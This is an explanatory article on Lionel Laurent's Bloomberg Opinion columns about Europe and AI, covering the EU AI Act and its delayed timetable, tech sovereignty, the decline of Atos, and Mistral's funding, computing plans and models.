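# Lionel Laurent's Bloomberg Opinion column on Europe, AI and tech sovereignty

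## Who is Lionel Laurent, and what does the column cover?

Lionel Laurent is a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of the financial news company Bloomberg. The column deals mostly with money and Europe, and covers France more than any other country. Since early 2023, Laurent has also written about how Europe will fare in artificial intelligence. The European Union was the first large jurisdiction to write a general law for AI, and Laurent often asks whether it can also produce its own AI companies and how far it can safely rely on American chips and software.

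In June 2023, the biography under the columns listed Laurent's beat as digital currencies, the European Union and France. Laurent had previously been a reporter for the news agency Reuters and the business magazine Forbes. By May 2024, the biography in the Taipei Times (2024) described Laurent as writing about "the future of money and the future of Europe". A colleague, Olson (2025), covers technology, according to Olson's own biography. This is probably a large part of the reason Laurent seldom explains how an AI model works and writes instead about who owns it, who pays for it and what Europe gains from it.

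Laurent still works like a reporter. For the June 2023 column, Laurent spoke to Dragos Tudorache, one of the two lawmakers who steered the AI law through the European Parliament, and in June 2025 moderated a panel on AI sovereignty at an industry conference, the Research and Applied AI Summit. The column draws on a fairly small group of experts, though. Tamlin Bason, an analyst at Bloomberg's own research arm, appears in two of the 2023 columns, and Leevi Saari, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, appears in one from 2024 and another from 2025.

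### What an opinion column is at Bloomberg

Laurent's columns are signed arguments, usually 500 to 800 words long. An April 2025 column (Laurent, 2025) carries a notice that it reflects the author's personal views, not necessarily those of the editorial board or of Bloomberg LP and its owners.

Coverage of one business deal shows how Laurent's column differs from news reporting. On 9 September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, announced that it would invest €1.3 billion in Mistral, an AI company in Paris. AP News' *ASML invests $1.5B in French AI startup Mistral, forming European tech alliance* (2025) reported the sum and briefly described both partners. The same day, Bloomberg's news story *Mistral Emerges as Last, Best Hope for European AI Contender* (2025) went further, calling the money a valuable dose of capital and credibility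 but adding that Mistral still had to prove it could survive against much larger American and Chinese rivals. Three days later Laurent, in *ASML-Mistral AI* (2025), used the same figures, joked that President Emmanuel Macron could not have scripted the week better, and wrote that the deal had a lot going for it.

So the newsroom's report also contains judgment, and news and opinion are less distinct than their labels suggest. But a columnist may take a side and tell governments what to do, as Laurent does in the closing paragraphs of most of the AI pieces. Columnists also take responsibility for their views by name, and Bloomberg's legal and tax news sites even put the name in the headline.

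Laurent's view of Europe's AI law is therefore not Bloomberg's view. Other Bloomberg Opinion writers also cover the law. *Europe's AI Law Needs a Smart Pause, Not a Stop* (Olson, 2025) discusses the campaign by European corporate leaders to delay it.

### Reprints and their headlines

Bloomberg reserves most of its text for subscribers, but it also licenses columns to other outlets, so readers without a subscription mostly read the column in reprints. These come from a South African technology site, a local paper in Everett, Washington, and newspapers in Taipei, Tokyo and India.

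Editors at these outlets change the column, especially its headline. Bloomberg's tax site ran the column of 18 June 2025, on the chip designer Nvidia's sales pitch to European governments, as Laurent's *Nvidia ‘Sovereign’ AI Goals at Odds With Reality* (2025). An Indian telecoms site ran the same opening under a more teasing headline, *Nvidia’s ‘Sovereign’ AI Could Win a Prize for Irony*, and attributed it to Bloomberg Opinion. Similarly, when the Indian broadcaster NDTV ran a September 2021 column on China's crackdown on cryptocurrency, its headline referred to Bitcoin "FOMO" (fear of missing out), while The Japan Times referred to Bitcoin's "appeal".

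The wording of a column can also differ slightly between versions. The Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank that Laurent cites in a column of May 2024, quotes on its website the sentence about its researchers, under Bloomberg's headline, *Europe's new power map, from ASML to the Arctic*. That quotation has "ASML's tech", while the Taipei reprint two days later has "ASML's technology". The difference is trivial, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on a single word or on any headline.

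Credits can also mislead. Advisor Perspectives (2025), a site for American financial advisers, printed the whole Nvidia column and credited it to Bloomberg News, the newsroom. The only clue to the author was a link to more articles by Laurent. The signed version on Bloomberg's tax site, with the same date and opening, confirms that Laurent wrote it.

### How much of the column is about AI?

An author page at The Japan Times lists 20 pieces by Lionel Laurent from November 2021 to July 2025. Only one has a headline about AI. Eight cover French politics and society, from pension protests to the Paris Olympics, and another five cover cryptocurrency and digital money.

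That page is a poor sample, however, because editors in Tokyo chose the columns they thought their readers would want. The South African site TechCentral has ten pieces, two on AI and eight on crypto and money. The Arab-owned daily Asharq Al-Awsat has ten, none of them on AI, but they date from 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. At least five more columns that were about AI or began with it ran elsewhere during the period the Japan Times page covers. On the day the Nvidia column came out, the Japan Times printed a Laurent column on dollar-backed digital coins.

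The page also leaves out most of what Laurent writes on any subject. The Japan Times ran three of the columns in September 2021. At that pace, Laurent would have written about 130 columns in the 44 months the later list covers, and the 20 listed would be about a seventh of them. The six known pieces on AI would again be about one in twenty. That share is a minimum, since it misses any AI columns that none of these outlets picked up, and the pace is a guess from one month.

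A count by topic also understates the theme, because the AI columns continue an argument about Europe's weakness in technology that Laurent was making well before ChatGPT. The list at NDTV includes a July 2019 column on Google and Facebook draining talent from Europe. In May 2022 Laurent doubted that the number of billion-dollar startups was a good measure of French innovation. Two months later, with Chris Hughes, Laurent was sceptical of a merger between the satellite companies Eutelsat and OneWeb. Its backers wanted a "European champion", a home-grown company that governments favour in the hope that it can rival foreign leaders, in this case Elon Musk's SpaceX and Amazon. The column on digital coins also fits the theme, because 95% of them are tied to the dollar and under 1% to the euro, and Laurent worried that they would entrench an American order in technology as well as in money.

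### The signed pieces on AI and European technology since 2023

Non-subscribers can read all or part of eight signed columns from 2023 onwards. Dates are from the outlet named in each entry, unless the entry gives Bloomberg's date.

- 20 February 2023, *Europe: the land that tech forgot*. Laurent explains Europe's lag in technology through the decline of the French IT company Atos. Full text at TechCentral.
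- 14 April 2023, *ChatGPT Is Knock Knock Knockin' on Spotify's Door*. On AI-made music and what it could do to the streaming business. NDTV's list has a summary only.
- 31 May 2023, *The AI gold rush will take humanity to some dark places*. On a scheme to record iris scans on a blockchain, and Silicon Valley's "savior complex". The Japan Times page has a headline and a summary.
- June 2023, on the EU's AI law in the week of a vote in the European Parliament. Full text in the Everett paper, the Herald.
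- 9 February 2024, *Actually, AI is coming for your job*. On white-collar work, with little about Europe in it. Full text at TechCentral.
- 15 May 2024 (Bloomberg's date), *Europe's new power map, from ASML to the Arctic*. A tour of the places that matter in a more industrial Europe, among them a supercomputer in a converted Finnish paper mill. Full text in the Taipei Times.
- 18 June 2025 (Bloomberg's date), on Nvidia and "sovereign" AI. Full text at Advisor Perspectives.
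- 12 September 2025 (Bloomberg's date), *ASML-Mistral AI: It's the Geopolitics, Stupid*. The opening is free on Bloomberg's legal news site, and the reprint of Laurent in India's *Financial Express* adds a few sentences on what ASML hopes to gain. The rest, including whatever Laurent says about the geopolitics of the title, is for subscribers.

Five of the eight columns listed are complete, and three of those (February 2023, June 2023 and June 2025) contain most of what Laurent has openly argued about Europe and AI. The free record of signed columns on AI stops in September 2025, two months before the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to amend the AI law. None of these outlets lists a signed column on AI from 2026, and the latest signed columns on NDTV's author page cover the Chinese retailer Shein (November 2025) and President Trump's tariff threats over Greenland (January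 2026).

### Tech sovereignty, Mistral and the AI Act

Tech sovereignty, one of three terms that recur in these columns, is the ability of a country or bloc to run and choose its technology without depending on a foreign government or company. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank that prefers the phrase "digital sovereignty", says the idea has become steadily more central in Europe over several years. It is now official policy. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Pierce, Charanzová and colleagues, 2026) describes the measures that the European Commission published on 3 June 2026 to reduce dependence on non-European suppliers. They include a second chips law, a strategy for open-source software and a proposed regulation that would define what counts as a "sovereign" cloud service.

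The word "sovereign" seems hard to pin down, since a regulation has to define it. An AI service rests on several layers: the machines that make chips, the chips, the data centres, the model, and the product a customer sees. Europe is strong in chipmaking machines, thanks to ASML, but weak in chips and data centres, which together are called compute. Gerut (2026), in *Getting control where we can*, summed up the difficulty in a headline: Europe wants sovereign AI, but most of the chips come from the United States. A government can therefore call a project sovereign because the building is on its soil, or because a local company trained the model, even when an American company supplies everything underneath.

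Most European hopes in AI rest on Mistral, which Arthur Mensch, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample founded in Paris in 2023. It builds large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg's newsroom, it was the only firm on the continent in September 2025 whose models competed with the leading ones. Mistral is known for open models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *Mistral*, writes that the company has made them a business strategy, while many of its larger rivals have retreated from them. ASML's investment valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, about the same as the nearly $14 billion Ostrovsky gives for April 2026.

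The AI Act is the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which the law firm HSF Kramer calls the first comprehensive one in the world. It sorts uses of AI by the threat they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and imposes stricter duties where the threat is greater. Spam filters and video games are in the lowest category, which has almost no obligations. Systems for uses the law lists as sensitive, such as recruitment, are considered high-risk and must meet requirements before anyone may sell them. The law bans a few practices outright. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, such as Mistral's or OpenAI's, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies use to build their products.

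Debates about the AI Act are often also about sovereignty. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2025) warned that the EU could lose democratic oversight and its credibility as a rule-setter by turning towards deregulation. She argued that Europe should pursue sovereignty by investing more and building its own digital infrastructure. Many in the industry see the rules as the obstacle. Laurent took up the question in June 2023, before Parliament, the Commission and member states had negotiated the Act's final text.

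## Does Laurent think the EU AI Act goes too far?

Laurent thinks the Act goes too far in places. When writing about the draft law in June 2023, Laurent objected to its complexity and its very broad high-risk category, but not to regulating AI as such. Laurent also worried that the law might set the bar too high for companies to innovate and still not high enough to prevent nasty surprises.

Laurent mostly sides with the regulators, though the column opens with the old quip that America innovates and Europe regulates. Laurent thinks AI is too important to leave without thorough rules and likes the draft Act's transparency duties best. Chatbots would have to disclose whether their makers had trained them on copyrighted material. Deepfakes would need labels, and developers of the models behind generative AI would have to catalogue their datasets and answer for how they used them. Laurent sees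 this partly as a question of dignity, since these systems take in a vast amount of what people have written and made. Tudorache, the lawmaker Laurent interviewed, rejected both self-regulation and "running into the woods" for fear that AI might one day wipe out humanity.

Laurent also has doubts about the Act. It was still unclear how it would fit with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which Italy had just used to block ChatGPT temporarily. The copyright duties might conflict with data-mining exceptions that the EU had granted when creative industries were less worried about AI. The costs might favour large American companies over European ones. Laurent suggests mild remedies, including what the analyst Tamlin Bason called a "middle ground" on restrictions, more links between universities, startups and investors, and more coordination through the G7 group of rich democracies.

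### The lawyer and the invented cases

Laurent's best example is a lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a court motion and doesn't realise that the motion is full of case law that does not exist. Was the lawyer using the product as intended, or misusing it?

Makers of most products, such as lifts, decide what the product is for and check it against the safety requirements for that purpose before selling it. If a buyer uses it for something else, responsibility shifts towards the buyer. The AI Act borrows this method, but a chatbot has no single purpose. When a lawyer uses one to draft a motion and it invents citations, the maker should have tested for this if drafting motions is an intended use, but the lawyer is to blame if it is misuse. Often a third company has built a legal research tool on somebody else's model, which makes it even harder to say who should have checked what. The risk category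 can also change with the use. The same model may be subject to almost no duties when it writes a birthday poem, yet become part of a high-risk system when a recruiter uses it to sort CVs.

Lawmakers partly addressed this problem. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, Parliament and member states added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The chapter's duties depend on a model's capabilities, so they apply before anyone knows how a customer will use the model.

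The gap remains, however. Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels economic think tank, points out that most of the Act's requirements still depend on an application's intended purpose, so they miss unexpected harmful uses. Its example is "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) banned the practice. The ban covers systems built to make such images and, to account for likely misuse, systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. It therefore goes beyond intended purpose, but the same regulation now uses the provider's stated purpose to decide whether a system counts as a safety component. Neither change addresses invented case law.

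Laurent found the law both too broad and too weak. City Journal, an American conservative magazine, made a similar complaint after the Parliament's vote on 13 March 2024, but it focused on catastrophic risk, which it said the Act largely neglected, while Laurent was concerned with more ordinary failures.

### When did the Act actually start?

Laurent wrote that the Act might not come into force until 2026. It actually entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the general date of application for its duties was 2 August 2026. In practice, then, Laurent had the right year, though he was too optimistic about the high-risk rules.

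| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, among them social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
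| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that includes the July 2026 regulation. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, and the AI part took effect on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

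The EU needed the delay mainly because hardly any of the technical standards for the high-risk rules exist. Companies can show that they comply by following these standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, a month before Laurent's column, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Many national authorities were also late. The EU admits in the regulation's preamble that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected".

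The delay partly vindicates Laurent, since a law is too complicated for its timetable if nobody can follow it until many unwritten standards are finished. But lawmakers blamed late preparation and said they did not want to reduce protection. The Observer said the EU gave in to fierce lobbying by Big Tech, the largest US technology companies. It also reported the Commission's estimate that a wider set of measures would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. Both explanations may well be true, since the missing standards would have made it hard for the EU to resist lobbying for a delay.

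### France and the fight over general-purpose models

Laurent expected countries such as France to push for exemptions for smaller businesses because they were nervous about losing more ground to the United States. France did push for them, although the main dispute was about something else.

The Commission had drafted the Act before ChatGPT existed. Haber (2024), in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act*, describes how the chatbot's arrival almost derailed the law. Negotiators had to decide late in the process whether to regulate the models themselves. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral, then a few months old, stood to gain, but so did OpenAI and Google. The three governments lost, and the chapter on general-purpose models became law.

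The 2024 Act did include several concessions for small firms, and the Omnibus extends them to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized business. Laurent was therefore right about France's mood but only half right about the form of its demand.

### Do the rules favour American giants?

Laurent argues that the AI Act might entrench Europe's dependence on companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, because large incumbents are best placed to bear upfront compliance costs of an estimated $3 billion and fines of up to 7% of global revenue. This is the most important of Laurent's forecasts and the hardest to test. Laurent does not say who made the $3 billion estimate or whether it covers one company or the whole market, so there is little point in checking it. The final law kept the 7% ceiling only for banned practices, and most other breaches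 carry a ceiling of 3%.

The Act could still plausibly favour large companies. Documentation and legal advice cost a small company more in proportion to its sales. A fine set as a share of revenue doesn't in itself favour large companies, but a rich company can afford to take the risk. Laurent mentions that Adobe offered to compensate business customers if someone sued them over images from its Firefly tool, a promise a startup could hardly make. Even Bruegel, which defends the Act, accepts that regulation can favour market concentration by burdening small companies disproportionately.

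Europe still depends on American technology. The Economist's *How Europe regulated itself into American vassalage* (2026) lists phones, cloud computing and the AI models that European businesses now use, and attributes the dependence to regulation in its headline. But the AI Act can't explain much of it. The high-risk rules, which are the broadest and probably the costliest, do not yet apply to anyone. The duties for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and an opinion piece in Fortune (2025) argued that in practice mainly global giants would use the accompanying guidelines.

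The companies don't act as if EU rules help them. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. This counts somewhat against Laurent's forecast but doesn't refute it, because a company can dislike a rule and still be hurt less by it than its smaller rivals. A fair test will have to wait until about 2029, when the high-risk rules will have been in use for a while.

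Older EU rules offer some evidence on whether Brussels can hurt these companies. The Centre for European Reform (2025) lists a €1.2 billion fine for Meta in 2023 over data protection and €13 billion in back taxes that Apple had to pay Ireland, although the tax case has little to do with digital regulation. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest platforms. That law has also required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024.

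Laurent noted in February 2024 that Meta had recently gained $197 billion in market value in a single day. The 2023 fine comes to less than 1% of that. The White House evidently thinks the penalties matter, though, since it has threatened extra tariffs if the EU keeps fining American companies, according to a piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. EU law has cost Big Tech money and forced some changes to its products, but there is little sign that it has weakened these companies' position in the European market.

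### Would companies stay away?

Laurent also thought some firms might take a calculated risk and avoid the EU entirely, and pointed to Google, which had not yet launched its chatbot Bard there. Google launched Bard in the EU in July 2023, about a month after the column. A privacy regulator's questions under the GDPR had delayed the launch, and the AI Act was still a draft at the time.

Europeans did lose access to leading models three years later, but because of a decision by the American government, a possibility Laurent's column doesn't consider. Caudron writes in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Washington cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models on 12 June 2026. European compliance costs had nothing to do with that decision.

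### The "tight regulatory leash"

Eight months after the column on the Act, Laurent asked for a particular kind of tougher regulation. His February 2024 TechCentral column on white-collar jobs describes early experiments in which AI helped people work faster. Programmers using GitHub's Copilot assistant finished a task 55.8% sooner on average, and customer support agents with AI assistants completed 14% more tasks an hour. Less experienced workers seemed to gain most.

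Laurent doubts that this settles the matter. Someone has to catch the assistant's mistakes, and beginners are worse at that, so employers might demand more skill from new recruits. Carl-Benedikt Frey, an Oxford professor, offered Laurent a comparison with Uber, which made it easier to become a driver and lowered existing drivers' earnings. Laurent does not predict mass unemployment, but he thinks hoping for the best is not enough.

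The first of Laurent's three proposals is a "tight regulatory leash" on the top AI providers, to stop them from collecting workers' data en masse. He also proposes creating new work around AI, for example by making more AI chips at home, and providing a safety net such as a universal basic income.

Laurent doesn't mention the AI Act here, although the Parliament's final vote was about a month away. Still, the two columns are fairly consistent. In both, Laurent is strictest about what the biggest developers do with other people's data. The worry that the Act goes too far is about the long list of ordinary business uses it counts as high-risk. On this view, the part of the Act most worth having is the chapter on general-purpose models, which France tried to soften.

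The Act's constraints have been rather loose so far. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would. Makers of these models could be fined only from August 2026.

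### Two critics who disagree with each other

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, takes Laurent's complaint about the high-risk category much further. Writing on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Raposo says that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time without fixing this problem. In effect, Raposo argues that the delay was not the "smart pause" in the law that Laurent's colleague Olson had called for in July 2025.

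Gabriele Mazzini, the original draft's principal author, has doubts about the law too. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes him as saying in September 2025 that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws.

Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", which seems a little harsh. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, moved AI in machinery largely under the machinery rules, and softened the duty to train staff in using AI. But they kept the most contested part. *AI Act*, the European Commission's public guide to the amended law, still lists recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring as high-risk uses.

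Bruegel blames Europe's technology gap with the United States on its concentration in mid-tech industries such as cars, and also on expensive energy and scarce finance, rather than on regulation. Europe's share of the world's spending on high-tech research fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013, while the US share fell from 55% to 53%. The GDPR did not apply until 2018, and much of the AI Act does not apply yet, so neither can have caused that gap. Private investment in AI between 2013 and 2024 was $471 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the EU.

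The point about timing is strong, although a gap that opened before the Act doesn't show that the Act will do no harm later. Bruegel's other main argument, that China's best models are only about two months behind America's despite heavy regulation, is weaker. The Chinese rules it describes control what chatbots may say and where data may go, so we can learn little from them about the cost of certifying a recruitment tool in 27 countries.

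Laurent's position is between Raposo's and Bruegel's, though probably nearer to Bruegel's. In the June 2023 column, Laurent shares Raposo's dislike of a sprawling high-risk category, but suggests helping European technology by bringing universities, startups and investors together, and doesn't list any articles of the Act to repeal.

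## Why does Laurent think Europe trails in AI, and can French companies catch up?

In the column of 20 February 2023, *Europe: the land that tech forgot*, Laurent mostly blames low research spending and large companies that were slow to change, rather than regulation. The column gives the most space to a former executive's argument that failure costs too much in Europe. French AI has done better since then than the title suggests. Mistral still competes, but it is far behind the leading American labs and also behind the best Chinese open models.

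The column, which TechCentral reprinted, came out less than three months after ChatGPT. Laurent writes that Europe is where the chatbot "gets regulated, not invented", and regrets it. Some people blamed EU rules on data protection, large platforms and online content, but Laurent counters that Google looked far more frightened of ChatGPT than of any EU fine. This is a fair point about Google but a weaker one about startups, as his own worry about the cost of complying with the AI Act suggested four months later.

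### The decline of Atos

Laurent's main example is the IT company Atos, which Thierry Breton ran before becoming an EU commissioner. In early 2023, Breton wanted tougher rules for chatbots. Atos doubled its revenue and workforce in the 2010s by buying other companies, but it moved late from older IT systems to cloud computing. Meanwhile, Microsoft, Google and Amazon spent heavily on their own data centres and came to control two thirds of the world's cloud market. Atos was worth €13 billion in 2017. By February 2023 it needed €1.6 billion in extra funding for the year, roughly what the company was then worth.

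Airbus had proposed to invest in the big data and cybersecurity business that Atos planned to split off, which the column calls Evidian. Supporters presented the deal as a boost to European tech sovereignty. Laurent was unconvinced and called Atos a symptom of Europe's decline in technology rather than a remedy.

That judgment has held up well. Airbus dropped the plan in March 2023, then bid for a larger part of the business and dropped that bid in March 2024. Later that year, creditors exchanged debt for most of Atos's shares, and in 2025 the French state agreed to buy the company's supercomputer business.

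Laurent also uses European Commission data to compare companies' research spending in 2021. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent about $30 billion and Microsoft $23 billion, which put both among the world's top three. Volkswagen, with €15.6 billion, was the only EU company in the top ten. Airbus spent €2.9 billion and Atos €57 million.

The comparison with Atos is a little unfair, since a company that mostly runs other people's computer systems would never have had a research budget like Google's. Volkswagen is a more telling example, because Europe's biggest research budget was large even by American standards but belonged to a carmaker. Alphabet can afford to spend $30 billion partly because it already dominates its markets, so low research spending may be a result of Europe's lag as well as a cause of it.

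### Does failure cost too much in Europe?

Olivier Coste, a former Atos executive who had just published a book about Europe's lag in technology, argues that the real problem is how hard it is to close a failed project. By Coste's account, laying off engineers in the EU costs several hundred thousand euros per person, takes a long time to negotiate, and demotivates the people who stay. Companies that expect this will avoid projects that usually fail and keep improving what they already sell. Coste thinks this explains why Europe's old industrial companies spend more on research than its newer technology companies do.

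In a hypothetical example, a company hires 100 engineers for a project that has an 80% chance of failure, and will lay them all off if it fails.

- If severance is €300,000 each, the expected cost is 0.8 × 100 × €300,000 = €24 million.
- If severance is €50,000 each, the expected cost is 0.8 × 100 × €50,000 = €4 million.

The project has a one-in-five chance of success, so if it succeeds, it has to earn an extra €120 million to cover the expected cost of layoffs in the first case, but only €20 million in the second.

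Suppose the same engineers could work instead on a better gearbox, with a 10% chance of failure. Expected severance would be €3 million if layoffs are expensive and €0.5 million if they are cheap. The risky project's expected severance is €21 million higher than the gearbox's in the first case and €3.5 million higher in the second. Expensive layoffs therefore raise the cost of every project, but they raise it most for risky ones, which is why they matter for AI.

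The example also suggests weaknesses in the argument. Most of the cost disappears if the company can move its engineers to other work, as a growing company often can. And €24 million would have been over 40% of Atos's research spending in 2021 but less than 0.1% of Alphabet's. Severance might well deter a company like Atos from an ambitious project, but it can't by itself explain a gap of tens of billions.

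Coste's remedy is Danish-style "flexicurity" for technology jobs, which would let companies hire and fire more easily while ensuring that people who lost their jobs had enough income to live on. Laurent reports this with some sympathy but says it is far from a consensus view, and adds that Silicon Valley's mass layoffs at the time did not look like something to copy. He also mentions that Europe could fund more disruptive research, as the US defence research agency DARPA does, or pay its researchers better. He saw some hope in a €3.8 billion venture capital initiative from the European Investment Bank.

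### Other explanations since 2023

Later writers have mostly emphasized other causes. The economists Antonin Bergeaud and Jean Tirole, with André Loesekrug-Pietri, argue that Europe has plenty of savings but a divided market. According to a summary by the business school HEC Paris, they say that differences between countries in regulation, tax and commerce prevent startups from growing. They propose completing the single market first and directing more savings into innovation and high-risk research.

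Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, gave French members of parliament a different list in May 2026. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*, reports that he complained mainly of low investment, administrative obstacles, a lag in energy and governments' failure to use their purchasing power to help industry. Layoffs are not on that list, perhaps only because his company is growing. Mistral has also published its own proposals for European AI. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2026), in *Can Europe have its AI moment?*, took an optimistic message from the proposals' launch in Brussels, that Europe already has the universities and a market of 450 million people and needs to act accordingly.

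These explanations are compatible with Coste's. In the example above, a company could tolerate expensive layoffs if a successful product earned €120 million more, and earning that is easier in one large market than in 27 separate ones. Bruegel's finding that European industry is concentrated in mid-tech fits Coste's account and most of the others equally well, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

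Coste's argument probably explains Atos better than it explains Mistral. A large company that survives a failed project has to pay for the layoffs. Investors in a startup can lose only what they put in, and they worry more about whether the company can raise enough money and find enough customers.

### Calls for a "European ChatGPT"

Laurent ended the column by joking that all that remained was for politicians to call for a "European ChatGPT". Some people in Paris had wanted something similar before ChatGPT existed. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* describes how Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, who runs the French health insurer Alan, began to worry in the summer of 2022 that Europe would miss out on AI as it had on the internet. He gave the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel a two-page proposal for a non-profit AI lab supported by the French state. After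 Samuelian-Werve met Mensch and two AI engineers from Meta, the group decided to start a company instead. Cédric O, a former minister under Macron, became an adviser and shareholder.

Mistral started in early 2023, around the time of Laurent's column. It has a chatbot, Le Chat, so a European ChatGPT now exists in a literal sense.

Politicians soon took up the cause. In May 2024, an interviewer asked President Macron how he would feel about a hypothetical purchase of Mistral by Microsoft. Bloomberg News' *Macron Says He’d Prefer That Mistral AI Grow ‘on Their Own’* (2024) reports that he wanted Mistral to stay independent and said Europe needed more "big players" in technology. By August 2026, the French government had gone further. Its budget minister, David Amiel, confirmed that it would hire only "sovereign" AI providers such as Mistral, a policy that excludes OpenAI.

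### How much money does Mistral have?

Investors valued Mistral at €5.8 billion in 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI was worth a reported $157 billion and Anthropic $60 billion. Mistral looked isolated by then, as well-financed startups in Germany and the UK had struggled or stopped making large models. Venture capitalists were speculating that someone would buy Mistral too, but Mensch denied that it was for sale and spoke of a stock market listing. Its valuation had doubled by September 2025, when ASML invested.

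In September 2026, Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. South Korea's Samsung led the round. *La Machine #91*, a newsletter on French technology, calls it the largest private equity round on record for a European tech company, but describes Mistral as still tiny beside OpenAI and Anthropic. Before this round, Mistral had raised about $3.1 billion in total, less than its American rivals are willing to spend in a year.

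Mistral did not publish its revenue for its first two years. In January 2026, Mensch said in Davos that revenue should pass €1 billion by the end of the year. Even if that forecast comes true, Mistral will be far behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Mistral's plan for one gigawatt

In August 2026, Mistral announced that it would build one gigawatt of computing capacity across Europe by 2030. Its first facility, near Paris, has 44 megawatts, so capacity would have to grow about 23-fold in four years. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand estimate in *La Machine #88* that this will take tens of billions in investment, and note that much of the capacity does not exist yet.

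The financing is the most original part of the plan. Lenders usually want signed customers before they fund a data centre, but customers want to see the data centre before they sign. Mistral asks large companies to commit for several years to what it calls European Compute Units, which give them access to future capacity. It can then borrow against those commitments, much as developers of power stations borrow against long-term contracts to sell electricity. The first customers include ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM and the French state-owned investor Caisse des Dépôts. But ASML owns part of Mistral, and the French state wants the company to succeed, so their commitments are weak evidence of demand from other customers.

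Microsoft, one of the companies that left Atos behind in the cloud, has since invested in Mistral and become its customer. In February 2024 it put €15 million into the startup and began offering Mistral's models to its own cloud customers. Fortune's *Microsoft just invested in the OpenAI of Europe* (2024) suggested that the partnership could make Microsoft less reliant on OpenAI. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand report in *La Machine #86* that by July 2026 Microsoft had signed a multibillion-dollar deal to use Mistral's computing capacity in Europe. Mistral uses Nvidia chips to provide that capacity.

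The spending gap is still enormous. Alphabet's capital expenditure was $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, about 13 times what Mistral raised in its record round.

### How good are Mistral's models?

Mistral's models were the weaker part of its case for most of 2026. In August, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that the company was still trying to catch up with the most capable models and depended on American technology to do so. The same month, Mistral began offering GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own platform. Many commentators concluded that Mistral had given up on building leading models and would become a cloud provider.

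O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand call that conclusion "pure nonsense". They argue that training a leading model is a different business from running models for companies, and that a company may get more from a slightly weaker model it trusts with its own data than from a better one it does not trust with that data. They add that customers will use several models and reserve the most expensive for the hardest work. These arguments are plausible, but it is hard to believe that Mistral would have turned to a Chinese model if its own had been as good, and in September Mensch was promising competitive ones "very soon".

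Mistral Large 4, which followed on 6 October 2026, has a trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) reports Mistral's claim that it will be the strongest open, or "open-weight", model outside China. The claim implies that China has a stronger open model, and it doesn't cover the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which nobody can download. In *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, Saillofest (2026) ranks France third in the world because of the new model, behind the United States and China, but finds the publicity more spectacular than the technology.

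Third place is an achievement for a company less than four years old, but a ranking of countries doesn't show how far apart they are. Mensch evidently doesn't want to settle for running other companies' models. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later in October he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on the frontier. The head of DeepL, a German translation company, agreed that Europe needs its own models.

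### H Company and the loss of founders

H Company, another Paris startup, has had a much harder time. All five founders had left by September 2026, about two years after they started it. The last to leave, former technology chief Laurent Sifre, went to Google DeepMind for a while and then joined Microsoft's AI research team in Paris. Gautier Cloix, former head of the French arm of the American data company Palantir, now leads H Company. It concentrates on agents that operate a web browser as a person would, for example to buy something or collect invoices.

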